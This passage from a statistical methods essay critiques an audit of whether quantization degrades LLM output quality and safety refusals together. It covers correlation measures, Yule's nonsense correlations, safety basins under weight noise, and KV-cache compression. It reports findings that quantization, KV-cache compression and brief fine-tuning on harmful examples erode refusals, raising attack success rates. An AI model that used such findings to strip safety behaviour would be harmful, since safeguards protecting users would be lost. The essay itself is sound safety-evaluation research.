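Across the GGUF quantization levels alone, quality and safety have a high positive correlation in both models, and in both the correlation comes from Q2_K. The models appear to differ, with quality and safety falling together in one but not the other, only when the calculation includes AWQ and GPTQ. If the switch of software raised the AWQ and GPTQ quality scores, a possibility discussed in the previous section, the negative correlation for Llama-3.2-1B could be an artifact.

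The choice of quality metric also affects the correlation, though less for these two models. When Banterhearts used the audit's coherence score instead of BERTScore, the correlation over all eight checkpoints was 0.77 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and −0.57 for Llama-3.2-1B.

### What r leaves out, and what other measures add

If every refusal change in the Qwen table were a tenth as large, r would still be 0.935. A model whose refusal rate falls 5 points at its worst dose can therefore have the same r as one whose rate falls 50, so an r near 1 doesn't show that the damage is large enough to matter.

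The regression slope restores this information. For Qwen2.5-1.5B the slope is 3.26, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.0 to 4.5 calculated from the scatter around the line. Along the GGUF ladder alone, the slopes are 3.8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 4.9 for Llama-3.2-1B, so the Llama model lost more refusals for each point of quality lost, although its correlation is slightly lower. The slope is as vulnerable to leverage as r is, and the line can fit individual checkpoints badly even when r is high. The line for all eight Qwen checkpoints predicts that refusals fall by 41 points under AWQ, but they fell by 25.

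*Spearman's rank correlation* applies the formula for r to ranks. When there are no ties, it is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a checkpoint's two ranks. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Σd² is 14, which gives 1 − 84/504 = 0.833. For Llama-3.2-1B, the result is −0.524. SaskOER's *Rank Correlation Coefficient Critical Values Table* (2020) gives a 5% threshold of 0.738 for eight pairs, so only the Qwen result passes.

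Ranks limit the influence of extreme values, since a fall of 14 points counts only as last place. In the Anscombe dataset with the single outlier, Spearman's correlation drops to 0.5 and is no longer significant. Ranks also capture curved relationships, provided they only rise or only fall. But here they can turn a small difference caused by noise into a difference of a full rank or more. In the Qwen data, Q8_0 has the best BERTScore change but only the fourth-best refusal change. That mismatch accounts for 9 of the total squared rank difference of 14, although the refusal change behind it is only two answers out of 220.

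Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are poorly suited to a relation that reverses direction, as in Llama-3.2-1B, where refusals collapsed at both ends of the quality scale. *Distance correlation*, introduced in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2008), is meant for such cases. It runs from 0 to 1, and its true value is zero only if the two variables are independent.

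*Introducing the discussion paper by Székely and Rizzo* (2010) describes the calculation in simple terms. It starts with two tables, one of the distances between every pair of checkpoints on the quality metric and one of the same distances on the safety metric. Each table is adjusted so that every row and column averages zero. Multiplying the tables entry by entry and averaging the results gives the squared distance covariance. Dividing by the corresponding quantities for each metric alone, as Pearson's formula does, and taking the square root gives the distance correlation. It is high when checkpoints that are far apart in quality also tend to be far apart in refusals, whatever the direction.

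The distance correlation is 0.95 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.75 for Llama-3.2-1B. Small samples push distance correlation upward, so the 0.75 is weaker evidence of a link that Pearson's r missed than it appears. Randomly pairing the Llama model's eight quality changes with its eight refusal changes typically gives about 0.5. Cuperlovic-Culf and colleagues recommend a version that corrects for this bias. On the same scale, the corrected figure stays near 0.95 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and falls to 0.64 for Llama-3.2-1B. Some sign of a link remains for the Llama model, but eight checkpoints are very few for a method this flexible.

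Distance correlation also has no sign. It can show that quality and refusals are related, but not whether they fall together or refusals fall as quality rises. Measuring coupling requires knowing the direction, so distance correlation can supplement r here but can't replace it. A scatterplot can show much of the same information with less effort. A statistics textbook from Green Tea Press advises readers to look at one before computing any correlation, and with only eight points there is no good reason to skip this step. The two clumps in the Qwen data and the two opposite collapses in the Llama data are obvious when plotted.

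None of these measures shows which metric fails first, because none of them uses the dose. Shuffling the dose labels among a model's checkpoints, while keeping each pair of scores together, doesn't change the results. The order matters to a team that relies on quality checks, because those checks warn of failing refusals in time only if quality breaks at a lower dose than refusals do.

Under GGUF quantization of Qwen2.5-1.5B, neither metric clearly degrades until Q2_K, where both do. In Llama-3.2-1B, the refusal rate has already fallen 13.6 points at Q3_K_S, one level earlier, while BERTScore has risen 1.0 point. Yet the two GGUF correlations are 0.99 and 0.92. Similarly, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals at a KV-cache compression setting where its perplexity was only 1.03 times the original. If heavier compression severely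 degraded both refusals and perplexity, the correlation over the whole series could still be high.

### The trouble with the asymmetry ratio

Banterhearts tries to measure the relative speed of the two declines with an *asymmetry ratio*, the absolute refusal change divided by the absolute BERTScore change. A ratio above 1 is supposed to mean that safety moves faster than quality. The ratio was above 1 at 37 of the 45 non-baseline checkpoints, or 82%, and this result is among the main findings in the technical report.

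The ratio becomes very large when quality barely changes. Its largest finite value is 262, for the Q6_K version of Mistral 7B, where BERTScore changed by −0.02 points and refusals by 5.00. Had BERTScore changed by −0.01 instead, the ratio would have been 500, and at −0.03 it would have been 167. BERTScore differences this small can't be measured reliably. The ratio is listed as infinite for the GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-3B, where BERTScore did not change to two decimal places.

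Because the ratio uses absolute values, it also hides the direction of the changes. Mistral at Q6_K has the largest finite ratio, but its refusal rate rose by 5 points, only slightly more than the standard error of about 4 points. The Q6_K version of Llama-3.2-3B has a ratio of 55 because it refused two more prompts out of 220. The GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, which had the worst loss of refusals in the audit, has a ratio of only 8. Anyone who used the ratio to decide which checkpoints to investigate first would start with the wrong ones.

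The threshold of 1 has no clear meaning either, since a point of BERTScore and a point of refusal rate are different units. ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score, rose by 27.3 points in the same GPTQ checkpoint. If Banterhearts had used ROUGE-L as the quality metric, the ratio would have been 2.5.

Even the 82% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because sampling error alone could produce a similar one. The refusal change has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, as the previous section calculated. If quantization had no effect on refusals and changed BERTScore by half a point, which is typical of the mild doses, the measured refusal change would still be larger than the BERTScore change more than 80% of the time. The large AWQ and GPTQ losses are far beyond this kind of error, but they are clear without computing a ratio.

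A regression slope is more stable because it is an average of the ratios (y − ȳ)/(x − x̄) weighted by (x − x̄)², so a checkpoint close to the average quality change has almost no influence. A single checkpoint has no slope, so it is best to report the two changes side by side, each with its standard error, because readers are less likely to misread "BERTScore −0.02, refusals +5.0 ± 4" than a ratio of 262.

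## Why two curves with a shared dose correlate, and how to compare their shapes

Correlations along a single model's dose ladder have a more basic problem than small samples or leverage, because the dose drives both curves. Any two metrics that fall as the dose rises will correlate, even if the damage to one has nothing to do with the damage to the other.

Three invented curves show how large this effect can be:

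| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight decline | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Quadratic decline | 100 | 99 | 96 | 91 | 84 | 75 | 64 |
| Sudden collapse | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The straight and quadratic declines correlate at 0.96. The straight decline and the sudden collapse correlate at 0.79, even though the first metric has lost 40 points before the second loses any. With seven checkpoints, both correlations are "significant" at the 5% level, which requires an r above 0.75.

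Real curves also correlate when they share only a dose. In the figures that Banterhearts lists, the BERTScore changes of Qwen2.5-1.5B at the six quantized GGUF levels correlate with the refusal changes of a different model, Llama-3.2-1B, at r = 0.98. That is higher than the 0.92 between the Llama model's refusals and its own BERTScore. Pairing Llama's BERTScore with Qwen's refusals gives 0.94. The text quality of one model can't affect the refusals of another, so these cross-model correlations come entirely from the shared dose. This check takes a minute with any two models measured at the same levels. If the within-model r isn't clearly higher than the cross-model r, it is weak evidence of a link between quality and safety.

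### Yule's nonsense correlations

Yule (1926) described this kind of problem in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* He compared the annual death rate with the share of marriages held in the Church of England from 1866 to 1911. Both fell over the period, and their correlation was 0.95. Yule called this correlation "simply sheer nonsense", even though by the ordinary test the odds against such a value arising by chance were many millions to one.

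The test fails because it assumes that each observation is independent of the one before. A death rate that is above average one year will probably be above average the next year too, so 46 years of data contain far less information than 46 independent pairs. Yule illustrated this with two sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Over a full cycle their correlation is zero, but over a short stretch each wave is usually rising or falling throughout, so r tends to be close to +1 or −1.

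Two unrelated series can correlate strongly by chance even when they are long. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, studied pairs of independent random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. In simulated walks of 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83.

The dose causes both declines in a pair of degradation curves. Yule, by contrast, refused to treat time itself as a cause and thought the correlation between his series was a fluke. Ernst and colleagues distinguish these cases, calling a correlation "spurious" when a third series produces it and "volatile" when it arises between independent series.

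This difference makes degradation curves more misleading. Independent random walks give negative correlations as often as positive ones, but two metrics that both deteriorate with dose will almost always give a positive r, so zero is the wrong benchmark for coupling. Yule also expected a nonsense correlation to disappear over a much longer record, whereas a longer dose ladder can increase r. Suppose quality collapses at dose 4 and safety at dose 5. Over doses 0 to 6, r is 0.73. If the experimenter adds doses 7 to 10, r rises to 0.83, even though both metrics have already failed by then and the new doses add no information about which failed first.

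### Taking out the effect of dose

A common remedy is to correlate the changes between successive doses instead of the scores themselves. This works for independent random walks, because the steps are independent even though the running totals are not. It also helps with some of the invented curves. The quadratic decline and the sudden collapse correlate at 0.89, but their step-to-step changes correlate at only 0.39.

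The method fails when both curves bend. Quadratic and cubic declines both get steeper at every step, so their step-to-step changes still correlate at 0.97. Yule noticed that the worst nonsense correlations come from series whose changes also follow a trend. If a decline is perfectly straight, all its changes are equal and the correlation is undefined. The correlation also depends heavily on timing, since two collapses at the same step give r = 1, but if one comes a single step later, r is −0.2. Each step-to-step change also contains only part of the total loss, but has as much sampling error as a change measured from the baseline.

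*Partial correlation* tries to remove the dose statistically. It fits a straight line to each metric against dose and correlates what is left over. If x is quality, y is safety and d is dose, then

r(xy | d) = (r(xy) − r(xd) × r(yd)) / √((1 − r(xd)²)(1 − r(yd)²))

This removes only the straight-line effect of dose. The quadratic and cubic declines still have a partial correlation of 0.98, because both curve away from their fitted straight lines in the same way. An experimenter could fit a more flexible curve, but with seven checkpoints that leaves few degrees of freedom. The most flexible option gives every dose its own average. With one checkpoint per dose, each score then equals its average, so no variation is left to correlate.

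Neither method changes the correlation much for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Across its seven GGUF checkpoints, including the baseline, r is 0.98. The step-to-step changes also correlate at 0.98, and the partial correlation given position on the ladder is 0.99. The joint collapse at Q2_K again dominates all three figures. Quality and safety collapsing at the same step may be meaningful, but this is a single observation.

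### Many random draws at one dose

The best remedy is to keep the dose constant. An experimenter could make 30 copies of a model, add weight noise of the same size but a different random pattern to each, and measure every copy's quality and safety. Because the dose is the same for every copy, it can't create a correlation between the two measurements. If r is still high, the noise patterns that damage quality most also tend to damage safety most. About 29 copies give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

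This is a realistic amount of work. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) averages safety over 100 random directions, though to measure a model's overall robustness. Here, each direction would also need a quality score.

The noise has to be large enough that some draws move the scores from their baseline, but not so large that every draw destroys the model. Otherwise there is no variation to correlate. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) report in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that different random directions gave nearly identical curves. The useful doses are probably near the point of collapse, and harder prompts may also help. Kaya's artificial errors of equal size did give varied results on jailbreak prompts, although six errors are too few for a correlation.

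Many perturbations involve no randomness, so rerunning them with a new seed gives the same result. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, eight models gave identical outputs on all 63 test prompts under three random seeds. To get variation without seeds, an experimenter can change the calibration texts for AWQ and GPTQ, or quantize a different layer each time for the KV cache. The KV cache study quantized one layer at a time to 3 bits. Quantizing only the first layer of Qwen-2.5-7B turned 68.8% of its refusals into compliance, while no single layer of Gemma-2-9B changed more than 5.4%. Measuring perplexity for each of these versions would make it possible to correlate perplexity with lost refusals across layers. However, the same bit-width can produce larger errors in some layers than in others, so part of the dose problem would remain.

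### Describing the shape of each curve

Since r ignores the order in which things fail, it helps to describe each curve separately and then compare the descriptions. Let m(0) be a metric's baseline score, m(d) its score at dose d, and m(min) the score of a completely broken model, which on a multiple-choice test is roughly the score from guessing. The share of the metric lost at dose d is

L(d) = (m(0) − m(d)) / (m(0) − m(min))

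The *onset dose* is the lowest dose at which L reaches a chosen threshold, such as 10%. The *half-loss dose* is the dose at which L reaches 50%. A simple measure of steepness is the distance between the doses at which L reaches 10% and 90%. A shorter distance means a steeper fall.

Chen and colleagues, for example, report the coding scores of Qwen2.5-7B under increasing weight noise. The score starts at 0.88 and is still 0.80 at a noise level of 0.003, then falls to 0.45 at 0.005, 0.11 at 0.0055 and zero at 0.006. If we interpolate linearly between the tested doses, the onset is at about 0.0031, the half-loss dose is 0.0050 and 90% loss is at 0.0056. The model keeps most of its coding ability over the first half of the range and loses most of it between 0.004 and 0.0055.

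The threshold has to be larger than the sampling error, or the onset will be the first measurement that noise pushes past it. For safety, an absolute threshold is usually better than a share of the total loss, which can mislead when the total is small. A refusal rate that falls by only 5 points in total reaches 50% of its loss after 2.5 points. *AsFT* (2025) uses an absolute threshold when it defines a *safety basin* as the region around a model's weights where the attack success rate stays below a fixed limit.

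From the two onsets, we can tell which metric fails first and over what range of doses only one has failed. We can't tell this from the correlation, which for the invented curves is 0.79 whether quality declines in a straight line and safety collapses suddenly, or the reverse. In the first case, quality has lost 40 points by dose 4 while safety is intact, so a quality check gives plenty of warning. In the second, safety has lost 40 points by dose 4 and the quality check detects nothing.

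### Does safety fall off a cliff while quality declines gently?

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the idea that safety and capability have differently shaped curves well known in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. They added random noise to each layer's weights, with a dose of 0.1 meaning noise a tenth of the weights' overall size. At each dose they gave the model 80 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and searched the answers for refusal phrases.

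In all four models, safety stayed flat near the original weights and then failed abruptly. A second way of labelling the answers and a second set of requests gave the same basin shape. By contrast, Peng and colleagues wrote that capability peaks at the original weights and declines gradually as noise is added.

The evidence for the capability half of that claim is thin. It comes from one model, Llama 2, perturbed in one random direction and tested on three subjects from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Even those curves don't all peak at the original weights. The model did slightly better on US foreign policy at a dose of 0.15, and its algebra score had a peak at 0.2.

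Sample answers from the same Llama 2 model show that either quality or safety can also degrade without the other. At a dose of −0.25 (the same noise subtracted instead of added), the model solved a simple arithmetic problem but gave instructions for creating a computer virus. At +0.25, it refused the virus request but failed to solve the arithmetic problem, responding that the question was unclear. At −0.5 and +0.5, it produced gibberish. These are single answers, so they prove little, but a curve that averages over directions would hide any such pattern.

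Chen and colleagues concluded instead that capability has basins too. They added noise of the same typical size to every weight in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, and used four benchmarks to measure general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. As the noise increased, all four abilities stayed almost constant at first and then collapsed.

They describe pretraining as creating a broad basin for basic capabilities, and later training as creating narrower basins for specific abilities. Only Mistral clearly fits this picture for safety, with a safety basin much smaller than its general-knowledge basin. In Llama and Qwen, those two basins were about the same size, and the coding basin was smaller. The raw Qwen scores do show a small difference, since safety stayed perfectly constant up to a noise level of 0.001, while mathematics and general knowledge stayed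 constant up to 0.0015, the next dose tested.

### Why the two studies disagree

In both studies, random noise leaves refusals of openly harmful requests unchanged until a sharp collapse. Their capability results differ, and model size can't be the reason, because the models in their main experiments were nearly the same size. Larger models did have wider basins, though. Chen and colleagues found no real basin in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, while the basin of the 32-billion version was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion one. Peng and colleagues also found a wider safety basin in the 13-billion version of Llama 2.

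Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the metrics. They say the 2024 study scored capability by the probability the model gave to answers, which shifts a little with any added noise. They instead measured whether a generated answer was correct, which can stay the same until the noise is large enough. When they switched to a probability-based benchmark, the Qwen curve became smooth.

If this explanation is right, much of the difference in shape in the 2024 study came from scoring safety as pass-or-fail and capability on a smooth scale. But it doesn't explain why Llama 2's perplexity, which is also based on probabilities, stayed low in that study until the dose passed 0.4. In general, both metrics should be scored the same way before their steepness is compared.

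The difficulty of the test also matters. Chen and colleagues observe that easier benchmarks tend to have wider basins. Most chat models refuse AdvBench requests easily, so a wide safety basin may partly reflect an easy test. Safety looks much less stable on harder prompts. Peng and colleagues found that the success of jailbreak prompts was very sensitive to small amounts of noise, and that some slightly perturbed models resisted these prompts better than the original model did. The almost linear jailbreak curve that Kaya measured has no flat region.

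Peng and colleagues also propose summarizing the shape with a single number, VISAGE, which is the average gap between the attack success rate and 100%. The average excludes doses where safety has failed completely, so a narrow basin and a wide one can get similar scores if both are equally safe inside. This makes VISAGE a poor substitute for an onset dose.

The direction of the perturbation can matter more than any of this. Random noise is spread over billions of weights, so it rarely moves them far in the most damaging direction. Chen and colleagues searched for that direction and found that even a small step along it destroyed every ability they tested.

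Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. The researchers also measured the curves along the path from Qwen2.5-7B to three fine-tuned versions. The curves on the path to an official update looked much like those for random noise, while the basins were narrower on the path to a version trained on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. On the path to a version trained for ten steps on harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly while general knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed intact. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning Llama 2 on ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate from near zero to 85% on the full AdvBench set, even though that model has a wide basin under random noise.

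Chen and colleagues prove that a wide basin under random noise also limits the damage from weight changes in every other direction, but this guarantee is extremely weak for real models. Qwen2.5-7B gives at least 90% safe answers under noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight. Across about 7 billion weights, that noise has a length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of roughly 250. The theorem guarantees at least 50% safe answers only for changes shorter than about 0.004, and only for a version of the model with noise added to its weights.

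A team therefore can't use a safety basin measured with random noise to predict how its model will respond to fine-tuning. The basin may not be much use for predicting the effects of quantization either, since Kaya found that real quantization errors had clearer effects than random errors of the same size.

### Which fails first when the KV cache is compressed?

The KV cache study is the best published test of onset order across models, because it reports perplexity and refusals at several bit-widths for eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. A separate classifier labelled each answer to the 520 AdvBench requests as a refusal or compliance.

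Safety collapsed at 6 bits in Qwen-2.5-7B but held until 2 bits in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, a four-bit spread in onset. Gemma's decline was also steeper than that of Yi-1.5-9B. Gemma lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits, whereas Yi lost 5% at 4 bits, 20% at 3 and 83% at 2. Because so few bit-widths were tested, we know only that each onset lies between two tested settings.

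These percentages are what the study calls *ConditionalFlip*, the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. They don't count requests that the original answered and the compressed model refuses. That makes a large difference to the study's best-known result, the loss of refusals in Mistral-7B at 4 bits:

| Model and cache precision | Perplexity relative to 16-bit | Original refusals lost | Change in refusal rate (points) |
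|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 1.03 | 15.2% | −1.2 |
| Mistral-7B, 3-bit | 1.35 | 17.1% | +0.4 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3-bit | 1.26 | 20.1% | −17.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 3-bit | 1.52 | 0.8% | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3-bit | 4.8 | 1.7% | +3.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3-bit | 9.1 | 51.6% | −46.1 |

At 4 bits, Mistral complied with about 50 requests that it had previously refused and refused about 44 that it had previously answered, so its overall refusal rate barely changed. This is better described as instability than as a general loss of safety. Mistral refused only 63% of the requests before compression, so many of them were probably close to its boundary between refusing and complying. The change in behaviour is still real, since compression to 8 bits flipped only 2.7% of its refusals, and any harmful request that now succeeds is a failure.

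The study's tables don't support its claim that, for "most models", perplexity stays near its baseline at bit-widths where alignment has already collapsed. If safety fails when at least 10% of the original refusals are lost, and quality fails when perplexity rises by more than 10%, then on AdvBench safety fails at a milder dose than quality in only one of the eleven models, Mistral-7B. If quality fails only when perplexity rises by more than 50%, the number is three. On HarmBench, a more varied set of harmful requests, the numbers are four with the 10% perplexity limit and five with the 50% limit.

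The result changes again when safety is measured by the ordinary refusal rate, as in the quantization audits. On both sets of requests, every listed setting at which the refusal rate fell by 10 points or more also had a perplexity at least 25% above the baseline, so a strict perplexity limit would have caught them all. In this study, then, the case against using perplexity as a warning depends mostly on counting the requests the model stopped refusing without subtracting those it started refusing.

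In several models quality failed first. At 3 bits, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B was nearly five times its baseline, yet the model refused slightly more of the AdvBench requests than before. On a separate set of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, its refusals rose from 7.6% to 30.4%. The model was getting worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which the refusal rate on harmful requests alone could not show.

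Onset doses also apply only to the compression method that produced them. The main results come from simulated quantization with evenly spaced levels, under which Qwen-2.5-7B lost 0.2% of its refusals at 8 bits. The researchers then ran the same model in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with two 8-bit floating-point formats for the cache. The e4m3 format flipped 7.1% of the refusals, and e5m2 flipped 30.3%, roughly 150 times the simulated rate.

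## Comparing and pooling correlations across models

An audit of six models produces six within-model correlations, and merging them into one number may be misleading. The table shows the correlations that Banterhearts lists between BERTScore and refusals, as counted by the program that looks for refusal phrases. The intervals come from Fisher's transformation, and each slope is the percentage-point change in refusals associated with a one-point increase in BERTScore.

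| Model | Checkpoints | r | 95% interval | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 0.94 | 0.68 to 0.99 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 0.57 | −0.62 to 0.97 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | −0.28 | −0.82 to 0.53 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8 | −0.46 | −0.88 to 0.36 | −5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | −0.61 | −0.97 to 0.59 | −2.3 |
| Phi-2 | 7 | −0.69 | −0.95 to 0.12 | −11.0 |
| All models pooled | 41 | 0.12 | −0.19 to 0.41 | 0.6 |

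The 41 checkpoints exclude the baselines and the AWQ and GPTQ versions of the two 7B models. With those four versions included, the pooled r is 0.13. Five of the six within-model intervals contain zero, so we can be fairly sure of the correlation's sign only for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### What goes into the pooled value

In the invented three-model example in the first section, nearly all of the pooled numerator came from differences between the models' averages. Here only 33.7 of the 465.5 comes from those differences, because the data are changes from baseline.

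Changes within the models contribute the other 431.8, the sum of six numbers that largely cancel. Qwen2.5-1.5B contributes +949.1, Llama-3.2-1B contributes −340.3, and the other four models together contribute −177.0. The table shows a strong relationship in only one model, although Banterhearts attributes the weak pooled correlation to strong within-model relationships that oppose each other.

Pooling also gives the most weight to the models whose quality changed most. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B account for 93% of the within-model variation in BERTScore. Phi-2 has by far the steepest slope but hardly affects the pooled result.

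### Is this Simpson's paradox?

Kadadekar calls the disagreement between models a direct instance of Simpson's paradox. Strictly, the paradox requires a trend within the groups that reverses when the groups are combined. The glossary in Banterhearts's report also defines it as a reversal, but the analysis counts any case where one model has a positive correlation and another has a negative one, even if pooling the models reverses no trend.

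These data don't show Simpson's paradox in the strict sense, because the six models have no common direction for pooling to reverse. The single slope that best fits the changes within models is +0.77, and the pooled slope is +0.56, so pooling doesn't change the sign.

In these data, the slope differs between models. For anyone hoping to use quality as a proxy for safety, this is a worse problem than a true Simpson's paradox, where separating the groups reveals a shared trend that might well hold for the next model too. When the slopes differ, it is hard to predict a seventh model's slope from the other six.

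There is some evidence that the slopes differ, but it depends on one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A single shared slope explains 2% of the within-model variation in refusals, while six separate slopes explain 36%. The standard test for equal slopes gives F = 3.03 and a p-value of about 0.03. Without Qwen2.5-1.5B, F falls to 0.72, and there is no evidence that the other five slopes differ from each other. The test assumes equal scatter around every model's line, which isn't true here, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, the data are better described as one model differing from the rest than as models with opposite trends, and the correlation in that one model comes from three collapsed checkpoints.

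### All 36 pairs split sign

The audit's best-known statistical result is that all 36 pairs of a quality metric and a safety metric correlate positively in some of the six models and negatively in others. The pairs combine three quality metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE-L and coherence) with three safety outcomes (refusal, truthfulness and resistance to bias). An automatic program and a judge model each score every safety outcome, and each pair appears both as raw scores and as changes from baseline, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36.

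If there were no coupling, each model's correlation would be positive or negative at random. A pair would split unless all six signs agreed, which has a probability of 2/64. We should therefore expect 62/64 (97%) of the 36 pairs to split, or about 35.

The raw and change versions of each pair are near-duplicates, so the 36 pairs amount to about 18 distinct ones. All 18 would split by chance 56% of the time, compared with 32% for 36 independent pairs. A result this likely without any coupling can't show that strong, opposed couplings exist.

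If every pair's correlations split in sign across the models, that is evidence against a strong coupling with the same sign in every model. If the true correlation were 0.8 in all six models, sampling error would still make a given pair split about 15% of the time, but it would be surprising for every pair to split. Checking for splits is a weak test for a more moderate coupling. If the true correlation were 0.5 in every model, a given pair would split about 60% of the time, because a correlation computed from five to eight checkpoints often has the wrong sign.

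Kadadekar acknowledges much of this, calling the result a "directional screen" rather than a set of significance claims corrected for the number of tests. The paper gives more weight to the hidden-danger checkpoints and does not claim that quality and safety are never correlated. The description in Banterhearts is less careful and lists the 36 splits as demonstrating Simpson's paradox.

The signs of the correlations also change easily. Phi-2's correlation between quality and refusals is −0.69 with BERTScore as the quality metric and +0.73 with coherence. For BERTScore and refusals, Kadadekar counts three models with positive correlations and three with negative ones, whereas Banterhearts counts two and four. If only the GGUF levels in Banterhearts's figures are used, Llama-3.2-1B's correlation becomes positive and the count is again three and three.

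Comparing correlations is more informative than counting signs. For coherence and refusals, r is −0.92 in Llama-3.2-3B (interval −0.99 to −0.63) and 0.77 in Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.15 to 0.96). Neither interval includes zero, so this pair is much better evidence than the count of 36 that models can have opposite couplings. But Banterhearts attributes the Llama result to Q3_K_S and Q2_K, where the phrase-matching program found more refusals and the judge found no change, so the Llama correlation may partly reflect how the program counts refusals.

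### One shared slope: repeated-measures correlation

Pooling data from several models properly requires first removing the differences between the models' averages. One way to do this is with repeated-measures correlation, which *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) explains for psychologists who measure the same people several times. The method fits a line to each person's data, with the same slope for everyone but a different intercept. In the paper's invented example, which has five pairs of measurements from each of ten people, the repeated-measures correlation is 0.96, but averaging each person's data first gives a correlation of 0.13.

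To apply the method here, treat each model as a person and each checkpoint as an occasion:

1. Subtract the model's average BERTScore change from each of its BERTScore changes, and do the same for refusals.
2. Put the results for all six models together.
3. Compute the ordinary correlation, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of checkpoints minus the number of models minus one, here 41 − 6 − 1 = 34.

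The products sum to 431.8, and the two sets of squares sum to 557.6 and 14,585.6, so the correlation is 431.8/√(557.6 × 14,585.6), or 0.15. Banterhearts reports the same value, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.46.

Bakdash and Marusich warn that a value near zero can occur when the slopes are all close to zero or when they are steep but point in different directions, and they recommend plotting the data to find out which. In this audit, the fitted slopes range from −11.0 to 3.3, so a value of 0.15 doesn't mean that quality and refusals are unrelated in each model.

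The other quality metrics give quite different results:

| Quality metric | Refusals counted by | Repeated-measures r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | phrase matching | 0.15 | −0.19 to 0.46 |
| ROUGE-L | phrase matching | −0.35 | −0.61 to −0.02 |
| Coherence | phrase matching | −0.27 | −0.55 to 0.06 |
| BERTScore | judge | −0.12 | −0.43 to 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | judge | −0.63 | −0.79 to −0.38 |
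| Coherence | judge | −0.58 | −0.76 to −0.30 |

The correlation of −0.63 between ROUGE-L and judged refusals is hard to reconcile with the claim that quality and safety have no stable link. Its p-value of 0.00004 is too small to be explained by the number of tests. Taken at face value, the correlation means that quantized checkpoints whose answers overlap more with the reference answers tend to refuse less. A team would then be wrong to treat good quality as a sign of safety, but an unexpected rise in ROUGE-L could serve as a warning that safety has declined.

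However, the correlation may come from a difference in software, because the GGUF checkpoints were run with different software from the AWQ and GPTQ ones. About 93% of the within-model variation in judged refusals lies between those two groups, so the −0.63 depends almost entirely on whether ROUGE-L was higher in the AWQ and GPTQ group. ROUGE-L rose sharply in both of that group's versions of Llama-3.2-1B and by 18 points in the GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-3B. If the software caused those gains while AWQ and GPTQ damaged refusals, ROUGE-L and refusals would correlate negatively even with no link between them.

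Kadadekar also reports that the correlation between ROUGE-L and judged refusals is positive in three models and negative in three. This split is compatible with an average correlation of −0.63 only because models with large changes count for more. The "no stable link" claim is therefore reasonable for BERTScore but unproven for ROUGE-L.

### Letting the slope vary: mixed-effects models

A *mixed-effects model* can describe an average relation and the differences between models at the same time. For checkpoint i of model m, it can take the form

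yₘᵢ = (a + uₘ) + (b + vₘ)xₘᵢ + eₘᵢ

Here x is the quality change, y is the refusal change and e is the remaining error. The average line has intercept a and slope b. The *random intercept* uₘ moves model m's line up or down, and the *random slope* vₘ makes it steeper or flatter. The method estimates how much uₘ and vₘ vary across models, usually assuming that both are normally distributed.

Banterhearts fitted only the random intercept, which assumes that all models share one slope (every vₘ is zero). The estimated slope is 0.78 for BERTScore (interval −0.77 to 2.32), −0.86 for ROUGE-L (−1.57 to −0.15) and −0.95 for coherence (−1.98 to 0.07). Only the ROUGE-L interval excludes zero.

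That interval is probably too narrow. Schielzeth and Forstmeier (2009), in *Conclusions beyond support*, show that a random intercept doesn't fully account for repeated measurements when the effect varies between individuals, so the estimates appear more precise than they are. When a study finds slopes of opposite sign across language models, it makes little sense to test the average effect with a method that assumes they all share the same slope.

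Banterhearts estimated the random-intercept variance as zero in every model it fitted, and interprets this as support for Simpson's paradox. A simpler explanation is that the analysis first subtracted each language model's averages from its data, which would have left no differences between those averages for the random intercept to describe. The published BERTScore slope and interval match what an ordinary regression gives after this subtraction.

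A rough way to let the slope vary by model is to treat the six BERTScore slopes as six observations. Their average is −2.4, with a 95% interval from −8.0 to 3.3. The shared-slope estimate was +0.77, so the sign of the average depends on whether each model is weighted equally or in proportion to how far its quality moved. Both intervals include zero, and neither average describes any of the six models well.

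Banterhearts says that a random-slope model would be more appropriate but would need at least 10 to 15 checkpoints per language model. More checkpoints would make each slope more precise, but estimating how widely slopes vary among language models in general requires testing more of them.

### Leaving one out
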